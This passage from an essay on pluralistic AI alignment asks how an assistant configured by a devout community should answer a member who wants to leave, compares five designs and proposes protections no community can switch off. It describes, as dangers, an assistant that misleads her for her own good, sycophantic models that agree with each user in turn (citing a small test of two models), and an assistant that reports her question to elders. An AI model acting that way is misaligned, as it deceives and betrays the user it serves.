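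Leibo and colleagues have less to say about conflicts inside a community. Their main aim is to prevent destabilising conflict, and they observe that a society can be stable because people accept its procedures, but also because of coercion or habit. A community whose dissenters are too frightened to speak may be very stable. Leibo and colleagues answer the charge of relativism by saying that the methods for managing conflict can be studied rigorously even if norms vary. That is a fair answer for disputes between communities, but what the common limits guarantee matters more for the 12 dissenters.

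Critics of Rawls's principles for peoples objected that a person's liberties would depend on which side of a border she lived on. If AI systems follow local norms, her liberties might depend on which assistant she uses. This is less of a problem if she can easily switch to another assistant, but it can be serious if her community controls her phone.

### A member asks how to leave

Suppose the devout community's leaders configure an assistant for its members. They tell it to explain the faith, help people keep the community's rules and encourage them to stay. The internal rule, which penalises leaving, is in force. A 25-year-old woman who grew up in the community asks the assistant how she can leave.

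*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) argues that asking whether an AI system is aligned makes little sense without asking for whom. It draws on economists' work on principals, who delegate a task, and agents, who carry it out. An AI system can have several principals with conflicting interests, including its developers, its users and other people it affects. In this case, the leaders set up the assistant and the woman is using it, so both have some claim to be its principal.

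| Design | Whom or what it follows | Answer to the woman |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate of the community | The leaders' instructions | States the penalty, encourages her to stay and declines to explain how to leave |
| Delegate of the user | Her request | Gives her a practical plan for leaving |
| Trustee judging by primary goods | What she needs whatever she decides | Explains her legal rights and the penalty, and helps her find money, housing and independent advice before she commits herself |
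| Trustee who treats the faith as true | Her salvation, as the faith understands it | Urges her to stay and may leave out anything that would make leaving easier |
| Spokesperson | The faith's teaching | Explains why the faith asks members to stay and what it says they owe one another |

A developer who only wants the assistant to follow instructions has to choose between the first two answers, because the leaders and the woman want opposite things. Training the assistant to please its users doesn't resolve this conflict either. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka argue in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) that an assistant may seem pluralistic only because it agrees with each person in turn. It might tell an elder that leaving would betray the community, and tell the woman that leaving would be brave. In a small test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o on questions about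 contested values, they found that both models tended to move towards the user's opinion and did poorly at giving principled reasons for the change.

The trustee that judges by primary goods would probably help her most, but the leaders could fairly object that they asked for an assistant that represents their faith and got a liberal adviser. The trustee that treats the faith as true is the most dangerous of the five, because it has a reason to mislead her for her own good and she may not notice.

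Spokesperson seems the best role for an assistant that a community configures. Such an assistant can present the faith in terms the 48 would recognise, which a general assistant may do badly. It could also tell her that some members understand the faith differently, so that she doesn't mistake the majority's view for everyone's. If the faith values only willing observance, an honest spokesperson would have to tell her that she should not stay out of fear. But the spokesperson represents the community, not her, and someone about to lose her home needs more than a good explanation of why other people want her to stay.

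The three designs proposed by Sorensen and colleagues don't remove the need for protection. If a woman were deciding whether to leave, a distributional model that matched the community might urge her to stay four times out of five and help her leave the fifth time. An Overton model would present both choices only if the person who set its limits counted leaving as a reasonable answer. A steerable model would follow whoever controlled the setting.

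The developer could instead let the community choose much of the assistant's character, but apply a common minimum that no community can switch off. In this case, it would have to include at least these protections:

- The assistant tells her who configured it and whose views it presents.
- It says nothing false about the law, the penalty or her options, and doesn't suggest that she has no choice.
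- If it won't help her leave, it says so plainly and tells her that she can get independent help elsewhere.
- Neither the assistant nor the developer reveals her question to the leaders or her family.
- If she is in danger, it tells her how to reach emergency help.
- It doesn't help anyone threaten her, track her or stop her from going.

Under this minimum, the assistant may still argue that she should stay. It doesn't have to draft her farewell letter or raise doubts with members who are content. The minimum mainly protects her knowledge of her options, so other people would still have to provide the money and housing she needs to leave.

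Confidentiality is probably the hardest of these protections to leave to local norms. Leibo and colleagues want assistants to know more about their users' circumstances, and they judge privacy by whether information flows appropriately. The leaders may sincerely think it appropriate for elders to know when a member is in spiritual trouble. If the assistant followed the community's norms, it could report such a member, and the 12 dissenters would soon stop asking it questions.

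The 48 may object that even this minimum makes the assistant disloyal to the community that set it up, but they also use systems that other people configure. A devout man might ask his individualist employer's assistant, which discourages religious observance, how to get time off for the holy day. He would want it to tell him the truth about his legal rights, admit whose side it was on and keep his question from his manager. He can want this without doubting his faith or valuing the freedom to revise it, so the argument doesn't depend on Rawls's conception of the person.

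A supporter who thinks that only the true faith deserves such loyalty will reject the comparison. For him, the minimum is a restriction that a company imposes, and the company should admit this in any rules it publishes. The woman still has the stronger claim, because she could lose her home before deciding whether to go, while he loses some control over a tool.

The developer also has to make sure that the minimum works in practice. LaCroix observes that the communities most affected by predictive policing systems have the least access to ways of correcting them. A dissenter is in much the same position if she can complain only to the leaders who configured the assistant, so she needs a way to report problems directly to the developer. The developer has to keep the leaders from reading the assistant's records too, because an assistant that never repeats her question doesn't protect her if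 they can look it up.
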